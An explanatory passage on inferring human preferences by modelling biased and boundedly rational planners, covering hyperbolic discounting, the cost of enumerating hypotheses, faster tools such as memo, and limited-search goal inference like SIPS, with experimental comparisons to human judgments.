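The online book classes even bandit problems as intractable. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. In one well-known exception, where the options are independent and the agent discounts exponentially forever, the planner can use the Gittins index to evaluate each option separately. That method relies on exponential discounting, so it does not work for an agent like Alice. A bias can therefore make planning harder by ruling out a shortcut that works for a rational agent.

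These results concern the worst case, and a computer can easily solve small POMDPs. But the observer has to solve a POMDP for every hypothesis about the agent.

### Fourteen million hypotheses

Evans and colleagues define a hypothesis by five components:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, β)

Evans and colleagues inferred the agent's initial beliefs, utilities, type, discount rate and noise level. The type Y is non-discounting, Naive or Sophisticated. Each component has an independent uniform prior over a bounded range. To compute the posterior, they replaced each continuous quantity with a grid of values and enumerated the combinations, using dynamic programming to avoid repeating calculations. The result is exact for the grid, but a true value between two grid points is not among the hypotheses.

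The size of such a grid is easy to estimate. The one below is an illustration, not the grid that Evans and colleagues used.

| Unknown | Number of values | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities of four restaurants | 10 each | 10,000 |
| Beliefs about whether two restaurants are open | 5 each | 250,000 |
| Noise level | 5 | 1,250,000 |
| No discounting, or one of two discounting types at 5 rates | 11 | 13,750,000 |

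This comes to about 14 million hypotheses, with only one unknown utility per restaurant. If the immediate and delayed utilities both varied, there would be eight utilities and 137.5 billion hypotheses.

On the 20-square map, two uncertain restaurants give 180 combinations of position and belief. With four actions and a limit of 11 steps, planning for one discounting agent takes about 48,000 operations. Planning for all 14 million hypotheses takes about 6 × 10¹¹ operations, or ten minutes at a billion per second. On the 14 by 14 grid from the previous section, with a 50-step deadline, it would take nearly five days.

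The online book adds another bias by extending the tuple with a cutoff C for agents that plan only a limited number of steps ahead. One of its examples gives C six possible values, which raises the total to 82.5 million hypotheses. The ten minutes increase to up to an hour and the five days to up to a month, although agents with the shortest cutoffs need less planning. The book describes two kinds of shortsightedness, each with its own cutoff, and including both at six values each would produce 495 million hypotheses.

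A coarser grid would save time, but it could miss the correct explanation. With the illustrative utilities above, Alice's walk requires the cafe's delayed utility to be between about 14.3 and 20.8. Below that range she would have gone to Donut South instead, and above it she would have walked past Donut North. A grid with values 7 apart might have no value in that range, and the observer would have to explain her walk by noise or some other bias.

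The worked examples in the book use far smaller grids. In one of them, a person has about ten days to finish a piece of work and waits until the last possible day. The observer considers 8 rewards for finishing, 5 noise levels and 5 discount rates, which makes 200 hypotheses. The observer knows everything else about the person.

Even this small example shows the benefit of modeling a bias. An observer that assumes no discounting infers from the delays that the person hardly cares about the work. With two days left, it assigns a probability of 0.005 to the person doing the work at the last minute. When the person does, it infers instead that they value the work highly but act almost at random. An observer that allows for Naive discounting puts the probability at about 0.2 and afterward barely changes its estimate of how randomly the person acts. It needs five times as many hypotheses, since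 the first observer considers only one discount rate.

### What people made of the same walks

Alice and Beth are fictional, like the aliens in the maze experiments, so Evans and colleagues also compared the model's conclusions with those of human judges. The researchers assumed that people are good at inferring one another's preferences in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the walker was fully informed about the restaurants, and they had seen two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. They then rated four explanations on a scale of 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above alternatives such as a desire for variety or a liking for long walks. Evans and colleagues had taken the four explanations from the most common answers in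 a pilot study, so people had come up with the idea of temptation themselves. However, the earlier walks and the assurance that the walker knew the area had already ruled out many rival explanations.

The second experiment took away this help. The participants, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's, saw no earlier walks and had no assurance that the walker was well informed. They wrote their own explanations, which Evans and colleagues sorted into categories that match parts of the model:

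| Explanation | Condition in the model |
|---|---|
| The walker does not know that Donut South is open | Believed probability that it is open is below 0.15 |
| The walker wrongly thinks the noodle shop is open | Believed probability that it is open is above 0.85 |
| The walker prefers Donut North to Donut South | Donut North has the higher utility |
| The walker gives in to temptation or avoids it | The type is Naive or Sophisticated |

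Few explanations fell outside these categories. Evans and colleagues scored each explanation by calculating how probable the walk was among agents that met its condition. The model's top three explanations for each walk matched the participants' top three. Explanations based on false beliefs or preferences also ranked above those based on temptation for both the model and the participants.

Bayesian inference produces this ranking because it favors explanations that hold across a wide range of utilities. Temptation explains Alice's walk only if the cafe is better than the donut by a moderate amount. In the illustration, if the cafe's delayed utility could be anything from 0 to 50 with equal probability, only 13% of that range would fit. A preference for Donut North over Donut South explains the walk under a much wider range of utilities. An observer who sees a single walk should therefore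 hesitate to diagnose a bias, and human observers do hesitate. A system that learned values this way would need to watch a person in several situations, or to know what the person knows.

In the third experiment, fifty people saw three walks by the same person, who went to the donut chain twice and once took Beth's longer route to the cafe. Under a model without time inconsistency, the inference is that the person prefers donuts and that the trip to the cafe was noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, and this probability is higher if the prior gives less weight to very noisy agents. Slightly more than half of the participants (54%) thought that the person preferred the cafe.

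Evans and colleagues present this as agreement between the model and a majority of participants, but they give the 54% a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the participants may have been evenly divided. The two figures also measure different things, because 0.59 is a degree of confidence and 54% is a share of people. If every participant had been 59% confident in the cafe and had given their best guess, all of them would have chosen it. The result does count against the simple rule that people prefer whatever they choose most often, since about half of the participants did not follow it.

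These experiments tested a model with two kinds of bias on a handful of walks through one small map. Evans and colleagues said one priority for further work was to find a standard besides human judgment.

### A new planner for each bias

Evans and colleagues wrote their agents in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language based on JavaScript, and the code for a hyperbolic discounter fits on half a page. They describe the language as a way to encode arbitrary biases. A researcher changes the agent's program, and the inference engine uses the new program to infer preferences from actions. This was much more convenient than deriving a new inference algorithm for each bias.

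The researcher still has to think of the bias and write the program. Evans and Goodman did this for several more cases in a 2015 workshop paper on bounded agents, part of which Evans and colleagues reproduced in conference slides. In one case, a friend asks a person for comments on a paper. The person can do nothing, or promise to help and then either do the work or put it off. Doing the work lowers the person's utility by 1, and each day with the promise unfulfilled lowers it very slightly. Once the work is done, the person receives a reward for every remaining day. In the observed behavior, the person promises at once and then does nothing for seven days. A perfect planner would never do this on purpose, because it would be better off making no promise. A Naive discounter promises because it expects to do the work tomorrow, and it expects the same thing again each day. An observer who allows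 for discounting infers that the person cares little about helping, and an observer who assumes perfect planning infers that the person cares even less.

Another bias is the neglect of rare events. On a hike, John chooses a spectacular peak that carries a small risk of disaster over a safer, lower one. If he weighed the risk correctly, he must value the view very highly. But he may have judged the climb by imagining a few ways it could go. If the risk is 1 in 100 and he imagines ten climbs, there is about a 90% chance that none of them ends in disaster. An observer who considers this possibility can explain his choice without assuming that he values the view so highly. To calculate the likelihood of his choice, though, the observer has to consider every set of outcomes John might have imagined and how he would have acted on each. This is easy when a climb can only end safely or in disaster,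 but much harder when there are many possible outcomes over several steps.

A reward-myopic agent ignores any reward that comes after its cutoff, while an update-myopic agent counts all future rewards but plans as if it will stop learning at the cutoff. Suppose an excellent restaurant and a bad one stand side by side a few blocks away, and the agent does not know which is which. A perfect planner would walk over and look inside. An update-myopic agent whose cutoff comes before it reaches the restaurants assumes that it would still be unable to tell them apart when it arrived, so it settles for a place it already knows.

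Each of these errors changes a different part of the planner:

| Error | Change to the planner | New unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounting | Values depend on the delay | Discount rate, and Naive or Sophisticated |
| False beliefs | A probability distribution takes the place of the known state | A prior probability for each uncertain fact |
| Neglect of rare events | A few imagined outcomes take the place of the exact average | Number of imagined outcomes |
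| Reward myopia | Planning stops at a cutoff | Cutoff |
| Update myopia | Imagined learning stops at a cutoff | Cutoff |

The changes have so little in common that no single parameter could cover them all, and code for one is of limited use for the next. Combining biases adds more work because the researcher has to decide how they interact. For example, the equation for an agent with both hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs has to specify what a Naive agent expects its future self to believe as well as want.

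The list of biases is also open-ended. The online book mentions forgetting, arithmetic mistakes, the effect of how a choice is worded, and the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, but its chapters on discounting and myopia implement none of these. Time inconsistency alone can take infinitely many forms, because any smooth discount curve other than an exponential one leads to preference reversals. The book uses the hyperbolic curve because it is simple and well studied, and notes that researchers have proposed others.

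People also have to learn how the world works, and they can make further errors as they learn. In a note left in the book's source text, the authors write that there are many learning algorithms, most with random or arbitrary elements, which makes it hard to predict precisely what a learner will do. Psychology has no complete catalog of biases that researchers could use to decide when to stop adding them.

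The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford announced the book as a way to teach readers to build richer models of human planning, including biases and bounded rationality. The book acknowledges that many POMDPs are easy to describe but impossible to solve exactly in practice, and a footnote adds that dynamic programming "helps but does not tame the beast". One demonstration measures how long an optimal agent takes to plan for a two-option bandit problem with 2 to 8 trials, and comes with a warning that the program takes a while to run. A comment in the source code of the restaurant search example describes the toy version as too small and includes the question of why the myopic agent is so slow.

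The book was meant to include a part on inference algorithms, with chapters on dynamic programming and on established techniques for inverse reinforcement learning. In the collected text, these chapters are marked as stubs and contain only a title, a one-line description and at most a brief note. The book therefore explains in detail how to write a biased agent but gives much less help with running inference on a larger problem.

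### Faster enumeration

Cognitive scientists continued to build models of this kind and ran into the same two difficulties. Writing the code for one model could take weeks, and running it could take days, according to MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds*. A group of these researchers compared their experiences at a conference lunch in June 2024, and the conversation led to a new programming language, memo. *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents memo as an answer to both problems.

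memo is a programming language with words for thinking, knowing, wanting and choosing. The programmer specifies what each agent knows and wants, and memo translates this into operations on arrays, which are large tables of numbers. Each unknown is one dimension of a table. A graphics processor (GPU) can then apply the same calculation to thousands of entries at once instead of one at a time.

MIT reports that *memo* models need up to three times fewer lines of code and that some run at least 3,000 times faster. According to *memo*'s PyPI page, a POMDP solver takes 15 lines. Researchers at nine universities use the language.

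The special vocabulary also prevents a common type of error. A program that models Beth has to keep the actual state of the noodle shop separate from her beliefs about it. If her planner could read the actual state, she would always know that the shop was closed, and the observer could never infer that she held a false belief. The compiler rejects programs in which one agent has direct access to another's mental state.

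A 3,000-fold speed-up would cut the time to compute the 14 million hypotheses on the illustrative 14 by 14 map from nearly five days to under two and a half minutes. Including the extra cutoff for myopia would bring the total to about 14 minutes. If computation at this scale confined Evans and colleagues to small maps, much of that obstacle has gone.

But the total still grows exponentially. The speed-up is only enough to add three more unknowns with ten values each, or 11 more items in the shopping example from the previous section, while a real supermarket stocks thousands of items.

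Memory is also a limit. The larger map has 1,764 combinations of position and belief, and storing one four-byte value for each combination under all 14 million hypotheses takes about 97 gigabytes. Storing separate values for each action or delay would take more. The program can process the hypotheses in batches, but it then loses some of the advantage of handling them all at once.

memo offers a partial way around the grid. Its calculations are differentiable, so a program can compute how the fit would change with a small change in k or β, and adjust these numbers step by step toward the best fit. This removes the need to try every value of a continuous unknown. However, it yields a single best explanation where enumeration yields the probability of each one, and the second experiment above shows how many explanations a single walk can have. There is also no gradient between a Naive agent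 and a Sophisticated one, or between a bias that the researcher included and one that nobody thought of.

Faster software therefore helps more with enumeration than with deciding which biases to list. It also shortens the time needed to write and test each new model. Joshua Tenenbaum, one of memo's developers, told MIT that work that could have taken a year might now take a week. A researcher could use the time saved to try many more biases than Evans and colleagues did, but would still have to choose them and decide how they combine.

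The researcher also has to specify the situation. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) observe that every probabilistic model of this kind so far describes a particular agent in a particular task, such as a student choosing among food trucks or someone playing tic-tac-toe. A model of a person in a maze includes the fact that people cannot walk through walls, and a model of a game includes its rules. They treat memo as a candidate for the general theory behind these models, because its vocabulary can describe any number of agents reasoning about one another to any depth. They leave knowledge of walls and games outside the language and discuss how a program could get it from elsewhere.

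Chandra and colleagues also consider minds that work differently from a typical adult's. Their example is a three-year-old who, on one hypothesis about child development, cannot yet represent a false belief. Changing the discount rate or noise level in a model of an adult would not produce a model of this child, so they change the syntax and semantics of the language.

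## Planning only as far as the observed agent plans

Value iteration computes an action for every state, including many the agent will never reach. People rarely plan so thoroughly. Someone who needs several keys to get through a maze may plan only as far as the first key, walk over to it, and then work out what to do next. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) bases its inference method on this habit. If the agent makes short plans and replans as it goes, the observer can guess a short plan for each possible goal and extend that plan only when the agent reaches its end.

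Under the same assumption, the agent makes mistakes because it stops planning too soon. Evans and colleagues wrote each bias into the planner separately, but this one mechanism might cover many human mistakes that would otherwise each need their own code.

### An agent with a random search budget

The main example is a game called Doors, Keys & Gems. An agent in a gridworld wants one of three gems, some of which are behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears, so an agent that uses its key on the wrong door may never reach its gem.

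The agent plans with A* search, a standard algorithm for finding short paths, which explores outward from the current state. For every state s that it could explore next, A* adds the cost of getting there, c(s), to a rough estimate of the cost still to come, h(s, g), where g is the goal. This estimate is a heuristic. In the gridworlds it can be as simple as the distance to the gem, ignoring walls and doors. Ordinary A* always explores the state with the lowest total and continues until it finds the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues changed both rules. Their agent draws a random budget for the number of states it will explore, from a distribution that makes very short and very long searches unlikely. In the speed tests the budget averaged 38 states. The agent also picks each state at random, with a preference for promising ones:

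P(s) ∝ exp(−(c(s) + h(s, g)) / γ)

This has the same form as the Boltzmann rule, but γ controls noise in the agent's thinking instead of in its actions. When the budget runs out, the agent follows the path to the last state it picked. It plans again only when it reaches the end of the path or ends up in a state the plan did not include.

Such an agent can lock itself out without any code written to produce that mistake. A square just past a locked door looks close to the gem, even if getting there uses up the agent's only key. If the budget runs out before the search reaches the second door, the agent sets off without noticing that it will need another key.

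### Following the agent with particles

An exact observer would have to consider every plan the agent might have made at every step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) instead, which approximates a probability distribution with a set of weighted guesses called particles. Each particle consists of a goal and a partial plan that an agent with that goal might be following. The algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), works like this:

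1. Draw a set of goals from the prior, one for each particle.
2. When a new observation arrives, check whether each particle's plan covers the current step. If it does not, run the noisy search to extend it.
3. Move each particle's imagined agent one step along its plan. Multiply the particle's weight by the probability of the observation, given where the imagined agent now is. A small allowance for faulty observation keeps near misses alive.
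4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, resample, which means copying heavy particles and dropping light ones.
5. After resampling, rejuvenate the particles by proposing changes to them. One kind of proposal switches a particle to a goal near the agent's current position. The other goes back to about the point where the particle's path left the observed one and plans again from there. An acceptance rule like PolicyWalk's decides whether to keep the change.

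A goal's probability is its share of the total weight. Rejuvenation matters because resampling can delete a goal that looks unlikely early on but is the true one.

The largest test problem had 20 goals and about 10³⁰ states. SIPS used 200 particles, ten for each goal, and explored about 13,300 states per trajectory, or 67 per particle, which is fewer than two searches of average length. A single sweep of value iteration over 10³⁰ states would take about 30 trillion years at a billion states per second. The amount of computation in SIPS depends on the number of goals, the number of particles for each, the search budget and how often the agent replans, but not directly on the number of states in the problem.

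### Speed and accuracy in four domains

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with Bayesian IRL, which ran value iteration for every goal. Full sweeps were impossible in the larger domains, so this baseline updated up to 250,000 states chosen at random. A second version, the "oracle", received all the test trajectories in advance and updated only the states in them. No observer could do this in real time, but it indicates how well value iteration would perform if its updates were limited to the relevant states.

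Besides Doors, Keys & Gems, the domains were Taxi, in which a taxi carries a passenger across a small grid; Block Words, in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words; and Intrusion Detection, in which a hacker attacks up to ten servers. The table gives the average seconds per observed step, and then how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the trajectory.

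| Domain | States | Goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL, random states | Bayesian IRL, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 125 | 3 | 2.55 s, 67% | 0.16 s, 92% | 0.12 s, 86% |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | about 10⁵ | 3 | 0.86 s, 74% | 154 s, 33% | 7.01 s, 80% |
| Block Words | about 10⁵ | 5 | 4.15 s, 91% | 63.6 s, 56% | 2.12 s, 96% |
| Intrusion Detection | about 10³⁰ | 20 | 28.0 s, 87% | 1,069 s, 5% | 6.00 s, 100% |

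SIPS was about 180 times faster than the random-state baseline in Doors, Keys & Gems and 38 times faster in Intrusion Detection. These ratios understate the difference because the baseline never produced an answer in either domain. Its scores of 33% with three goals and 5% with 20 goals are what guessing would achieve. The ratios are also unreliable because SIPS ran in Julia on one computer and the baselines ran in Python on a faster one. The number of states visited is a fairer measure, and SIPS visited about 120 times fewer in Doors, Keys & Gems and 19 times fewer in Intrusion Detection.

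SIPS did worse than value iteration in Taxi, which has only 125 states. Value iteration finishes almost at once there, and each observation then takes very little computation. SIPS was more accurate over the first half of the trajectories but much less accurate by the three-quarter mark. The oracle was also more accurate than SIPS at the three-quarter mark in every domain, and faster in all but Doors, Keys & Gems. Value iteration can therefore be quick and accurate even in a huge problem, provided it is given the relevant states.

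The supplement includes a more practical rival, plan recognition as planning. At every step, this method finds the best route from the agent's current position to each goal and compares its length with that of the best route from the start. On imperfect trajectories in Intrusion Detection, it always ranked the right goal first by the third quarter, compared with 80% of the time for SIPS, but it took 330 seconds per step instead of 27. It assumes that the agent can still reach every goal, so it fails once the agent has made a goal unreachable.

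Two features of the tests favored SIPS. The imperfect trajectories came from the same model of the agent that SIPS assumes, with the same settings. The timings also exclude rejuvenation, which is hard to tune and can add a lot of replanning. According to the supplement, rejuvenation is necessary for very poor or failed plans, and the demonstrations of failed plans used it, with three times as many particles per goal. The table therefore doesn't show how much computation SIPS needs to understand the kind of mistake that motivated it.

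### Failed plans and real players

In one demonstration, the agent wants the blue gem. It ignores two keys it will need, walks to the first of the doors in front of the gem and uses up its only key. SIPS rates the blue gem most likely to be the goal as soon as the agent turns toward that door, and still does after the agent is stuck. The oracle baseline rates the red gem most likely throughout. The baseline's probabilities stop changing once the agent can no longer reach any gem, because all actions are equally good when the goal is unattainable.

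Backtracking causes a milder problem. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes a fresh random error at each step, so it is fairly likely to walk back the way it came by accident. An observer who models people this way is therefore slow to infer that someone has gone back for a forgotten key.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked people to judge ten trajectories, six of them imperfect or failed. The correlation with people's average judgments was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the oracle baseline. This was a pilot study with eight participants according to the main text and five according to the supplement, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

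In a further test, five people played the games themselves, with 15 problems each in Doors, Keys & Gems and in Block Words. SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in the gem game and 73% in Block Words, again at the third quarter. This is a more direct test than checking agreement with onlookers, because the players were pursuing the goals themselves, though the experimenters had assigned them. SIPS scored 73% in the gem game and 87% in Block Words on artificial agents that matched its assumptions exactly.

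SIPS gave mixed results on artificial agents that did not plan as it assumed. In the gem game, accuracy rose to 90% when the agents used a better heuristic than the assumed one, because they wandered less. In Block Words, accuracy fell to 43% for agents that judged progress only by how many parts of the goal they had completed. Giving SIPS the correct heuristic did not help, because these agents behaved too erratically for anyone to infer their goals.

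### One planning run for every budget

SIPS samples a budget each time it runs a search. For some planners, the observer can instead evaluate all possible budgets together. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) pointed out in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* that this works for any anytime algorithm, which improves its answer in steps and can stop after any of them.

Value iteration in the three-by-three maze shows how, with a person bound for the bakery, three steps away by the left and five by the right. After k sweeps, the values describe someone who looks k steps ahead. Up to three steps ahead, both directions look equally costly, so the person steps left with probability 0.5. At four steps, the left route looks better by 1, and with β = 1 the probability rises to 0.73. At five steps or more it is 0.88, the figure for a perfect planner. A single run of five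 sweeps passes through every one of these predictions, whereas separate runs for the five budgets would take 15 sweeps. The observer then averages over the budgets:

P(a | s) = Σ_b P(b) P(a | s, b)

where b is the budget and P(b) is a distribution that the observer fits to the person's behavior. In the restaurant models, a cutoff with six possible values multiplied the planning by up to six. With an anytime planner, it need cost no more than the longest of the six.

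A budget also explains behavior that the Boltzmann rule cannot. Jacob and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers one of two exits but settles for the other when the route to its favorite is hard to find, even though the route is no longer than before. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of an action depends only on how good it is, not on how hard that is to work out.

They tested the method on three tasks. In the first, simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps walked through mazes with five exits. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. Because the agents followed the method's assumptions, this result shows that the inference works but not that people plan this way.

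The second task used 46,994 rounds of a game in which one person describes a color so that another can pick it out from three. A literal speaker uses any word that fits, while a more careful one considers how the listener will interpret the word, and each further step of this reasoning uses more of the budget. The inferred budgets were plausible, since the least successful pairs looked entirely literal and careful speaking appeared only in the hardest rounds. But they hardly improved prediction. Accuracy was 84.0% with a budget for each skill level and 83.9% with a noise level instead. With budgets that varied by difficulty, accuracy was 82.7%, slightly below the 83.3% for a model with no reasoning about the other player.

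For chess, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search as the planner, which examines promising sequences of moves one at a time. They first trained a network on about six million human moves, then fitted budgets to groups of players. The best models predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 42.1% for the network without search and 43.8% for the best alternative method of modeling differences between players. Inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. Because the players' goal was already known, Jacob and colleagues inferred only how people think, not what they want.

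The saving applies to only one unknown. Changing the rewards changes the values from the first sweep onward, so each set of rewards still needs its own run.

### Misspelled words and dropped blocks

A limited planning budget does not explain every mistake, so Alanqary, Lin and colleagues added two more kinds of error to the SIPS agent in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021). The agent sometimes carries out an action it did not plan, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. In Block Words, it can also briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, which they modeled as a random rearrangement of the letters.

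The study used 16 trajectories for each game, some without mistakes and others with particular kinds of mistake. People judged the agent's goal as they watched all 16 in the gem game or ten of the 16 in Block Words. In one Block Words trajectory, the agent builds "paer", notices the error and corrects it to "pear". People recognized that the goal was "pear" as soon as all four letters were in the tower. A Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely, because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.87 in the gem game and 0.86 in Block Words. Overall, it matched their judgments better than the Boltzmann model or any version of the full model with one kind of error removed.

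The extra detail did not always help. On gem trajectories with only accidental actions, the Boltzmann model did slightly better than the full model. It also matched people well on the shortsighted plans in Block Words. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that random noise explained those mistakes well enough because they took only one or two moves to undo. A model of planning is most useful when a mistake lasts many moves or cannot be undone.

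People could often infer the goal without identifying the error. When asked what had gone wrong in Block Words, they correctly described an accidental action only 20% of the time. A system that helps someone finish a tower might not need to diagnose the error either, but a system that learns values from a habit like smoking would, because the value it infers depends on the diagnosis.

Each added error also brings back the problem of listing biases, because rearranging letters doesn't help model confusion between two restaurants. Alanqary and colleagues note that they left out time inconsistency and wrong beliefs about how the world works.

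### Guessing goals without a list

SIPS needs a list of goals and about ten particles for each. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) does without this list. In its version of Block Words, the agent could be spelling any English word of three to eight letters that the available blocks allowed, which left between 145 and 807 possible words.

Their algorithm gets its hypotheses from what the agent has built so far. If the agent has stacked "ink", the algorithm uses a simple statistical model of spelling to propose completions such as "pink". It then uses inverse planning to check each proposal against the agent's actions. If the agent next puts a T on top of the P, "pink" is still a natural completion of "ink", but someone spelling it would be unlikely to cover the P they need. At every step, the algorithm proposes N new words, works out how well each explains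 all the actions so far, updates the words it already had and keeps at most N. It divides each new word's weight by the probability of proposing that word, so that words don't gain weight just because they are likely to be proposed.

Checking every word takes time proportional to G × B × T, where G is the number of goals (here, words), B the search budget and T the number of steps. With 807 words and the budget of 100 that fitted people best, each action requires up to 80,700 units of search. An observer that keeps two words and proposes two more needs at most 2,200 units at the tenth action, including the search needed to trace the new words back to the start.

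One hundred people acted as observers in the same game. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how much each model's guesses overlapped with theirs, on a scale where 1 means identical. The two-word version scored 0.35, checking every word scored 0.31, and completing words without inverse planning scored 0.30 to 0.32. Two halves of the human group scored only 0.44 against each other. The differences between models are small, but completion alone did clearly worse in the scenarios designed to make obvious guesses irrational.

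Similarity to people is a mixed benefit for value learning, because the small sample matched people partly by reproducing their weaknesses, such as persisting with words suggested by an early, misleading move. The method also needs a good source of suggestions. Half-built words suggest their completions, and boiling water may suggest tea, but there is no ready-made list of what people want from their lives.

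### Perfect plans from the states that matter

The agent in the 2024 study chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, using cost estimates from a limited search, whereas the original agent followed a noisy partial plan. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) had already removed the limit on search. Its observer watches a person and a robot cooperate to fetch one of four gems. The observer uses the true cost of the shortest route to each gem, but computes it only for states the team visits, with a version of A* that reuses earlier searches. The calculation is exact and involves no sampling. The observer's judgments correlated with people's at 0.93 when people saw only actions and at 0.97 when they also read an instruction to the robot.

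This separates two ideas that SIPS had combined, that the agent thinks only briefly and that the observer plans only from the agent's own path. Planning only from the agent's path can save a lot of computation by itself, which fits the oracle's results in the original tests. It works best when the outcomes of actions are certain, because the observer then needs a path instead of a policy for every contingency. But assuming that the agent plans perfectly again makes it hard to understand someone who has irreversibly failed.

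Later work used the same shortcut to infer more unknowns. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that infers an agent's rewards, costs and beliefs together with its goal. In a deterministic world, a goal's value is its reward minus the cost of the shortest path to it. The algorithm finds each path cost with A* and stores it, so a hypothesis that changes only the rewards needs no new search.

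The test problems still stayed small. For *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) recruited 222 people to play a treasure hunt modeled on Doors, Keys & Gems, with three chests on a small map. Players could pay to watch an expert and infer from its movements which wizard held a magic amulet. The predictions of a model that weighed the likely value of watching against its cost had a correlation of 0.83 with how long people watched. Faster inference might not have led to a bigger map, because the researchers needed situations simple enough to tell competing theories apart.

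Robotics researchers have more reason to work outside gridworlds. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) infer the purpose behind one to three demonstrations, such as putting utensils in a pot upright and in order of size. A vision-language model proposes candidate purposes. To score a candidate, the planner must find other ways to achieve it, because a detour is evidence of an intermediate goal only if a more direct route was available. It must also sample many possible motions for each way, whereas a robot that only had to act could stop at the first workable one. Zandonati and colleagues call the exact likelihood computationally intractable and approximate it by computing many motions in parallel on a graphics processor. They also store the results so that candidates with the same planning problem can share them. Success on new layouts and objects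 was 34 percentage points higher than for comparable systems without this inference after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three.

### Limited search in place of a list of biases

In the shopping example, a person on a 14 by 14 grid may want any combination of ten items. Planning fully for all 1,024 combinations took about 1.5 × 10¹¹ operations. SIPS with ten particles per combination and 38 states per search would explore about 390,000 states to form its first plans, though nobody has tested whether ten particles would be enough in such a problem. Short plans avoid most of the computation that a large world requires, but each further item still doubles the number of possible goals.

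The savings also depend on an accurate model of the world. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote theirs in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language in which a researcher lists every possible action with its conditions and effects. The observer and the agent share this model, and in the experiments every action had only one possible outcome. A page of such code can describe a maze with keys, but not a smoker's life, and any consequence missing from the model will also be missing from the plans.

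Limited search can explain why a person harms themselves when the consequences lie further ahead than they planned. It explains Alice much less well, who set off for the vegetarian cafe but stopped at Donut North. A SIPS agent has one goal throughout, so an agent bound for the cafe would have walked past. The observer would have to conclude that Alice wanted a donut from the start and overlooked the nearer branch. Beth is even harder to explain, because she took a longer route after foreseeing her own weakness. The smoker who knows the risks and regrets each cigarette is not failing to look ahead either. In all three cases, the person's preferences change over time, and a larger search budget would not help them.

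Evidence from real behavior supports limited foresight as a partial explanation of how people act. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Their model infers one reward function for everyone and a planning depth that varies with the situation. It correctly predicted 65% of actions in the crossing task and 72% in the driving task, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. Measures based on the inferred depth also correlated with people's reported anxiety and impulsivity. But "depth" is used loosely here, because the model also includes a learned estimate of everything beyond that depth. Kim and colleagues also note that many combinations of reward and planning process can produce the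 same behavior, so better predictions do not confirm that the inferred reward is right.

Other work infers the limits on a person's thinking. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* estimates how much a person plans, rather than what they want, and selects the environments that would reveal the most about this. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) studies attention. It models a driver who plans in a simplified scene containing only the objects they notice, so a driver with a bias against noticing ice may plan a route straight across it.

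This is a specific psychological bias that search budgets leave out, and modeling it again requires a lot of computation. Ten objects, each either included or left out, allow 1,024 simplified scenes, and each scene needs its own plan. In a small driving grid, Banerjee and colleagues could compute all the plans exactly, and they tried to recover the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers. They recovered a bias about traffic cones more accurately than one about parked cars. Hitting a parked car is penalized so heavily that any driver who plans sensibly will notice the car, so a bias about parked cars has little effect on their driving. For realistic traffic, they used a network trained beforehand instead of computing plans during inference.

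## Replacing the planner with a trained network

Training a neural network moves computation from inference to an earlier stage, so one round of training can serve many later inferences. Researchers have done this in three ways. The first is to train a network to plan as the observed agent does, which the observer then runs in place of a planner. The second, called amortized inference, is to train a network to go directly from behavior to a probability for each hypothesis. The third is to fit the agent's values and rewards at the same time, without solving a planning problem to completion.

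The driving study by Banerjee and colleagues includes a simple example of a network that plans. To avoid making a separate plan for every set of objects a driver might notice in realistic traffic, they deleted objects from the input of a single driving network. If a parked car is deleted, the network's output predicts what a driver who overlooked the car would do. After training, each scene takes one forward pass (one calculation through the network) per time step. Testing a different strength of bias takes even less computation, because it changes only how likely the driver is to have each scene in mind. The researchers still had to specify the biases, and they simulated the drivers.

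### Learning how the agent plans

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the biases as well. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer that attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine acting on that inference might delete the draft because it expects the student to enjoy rewriting it.

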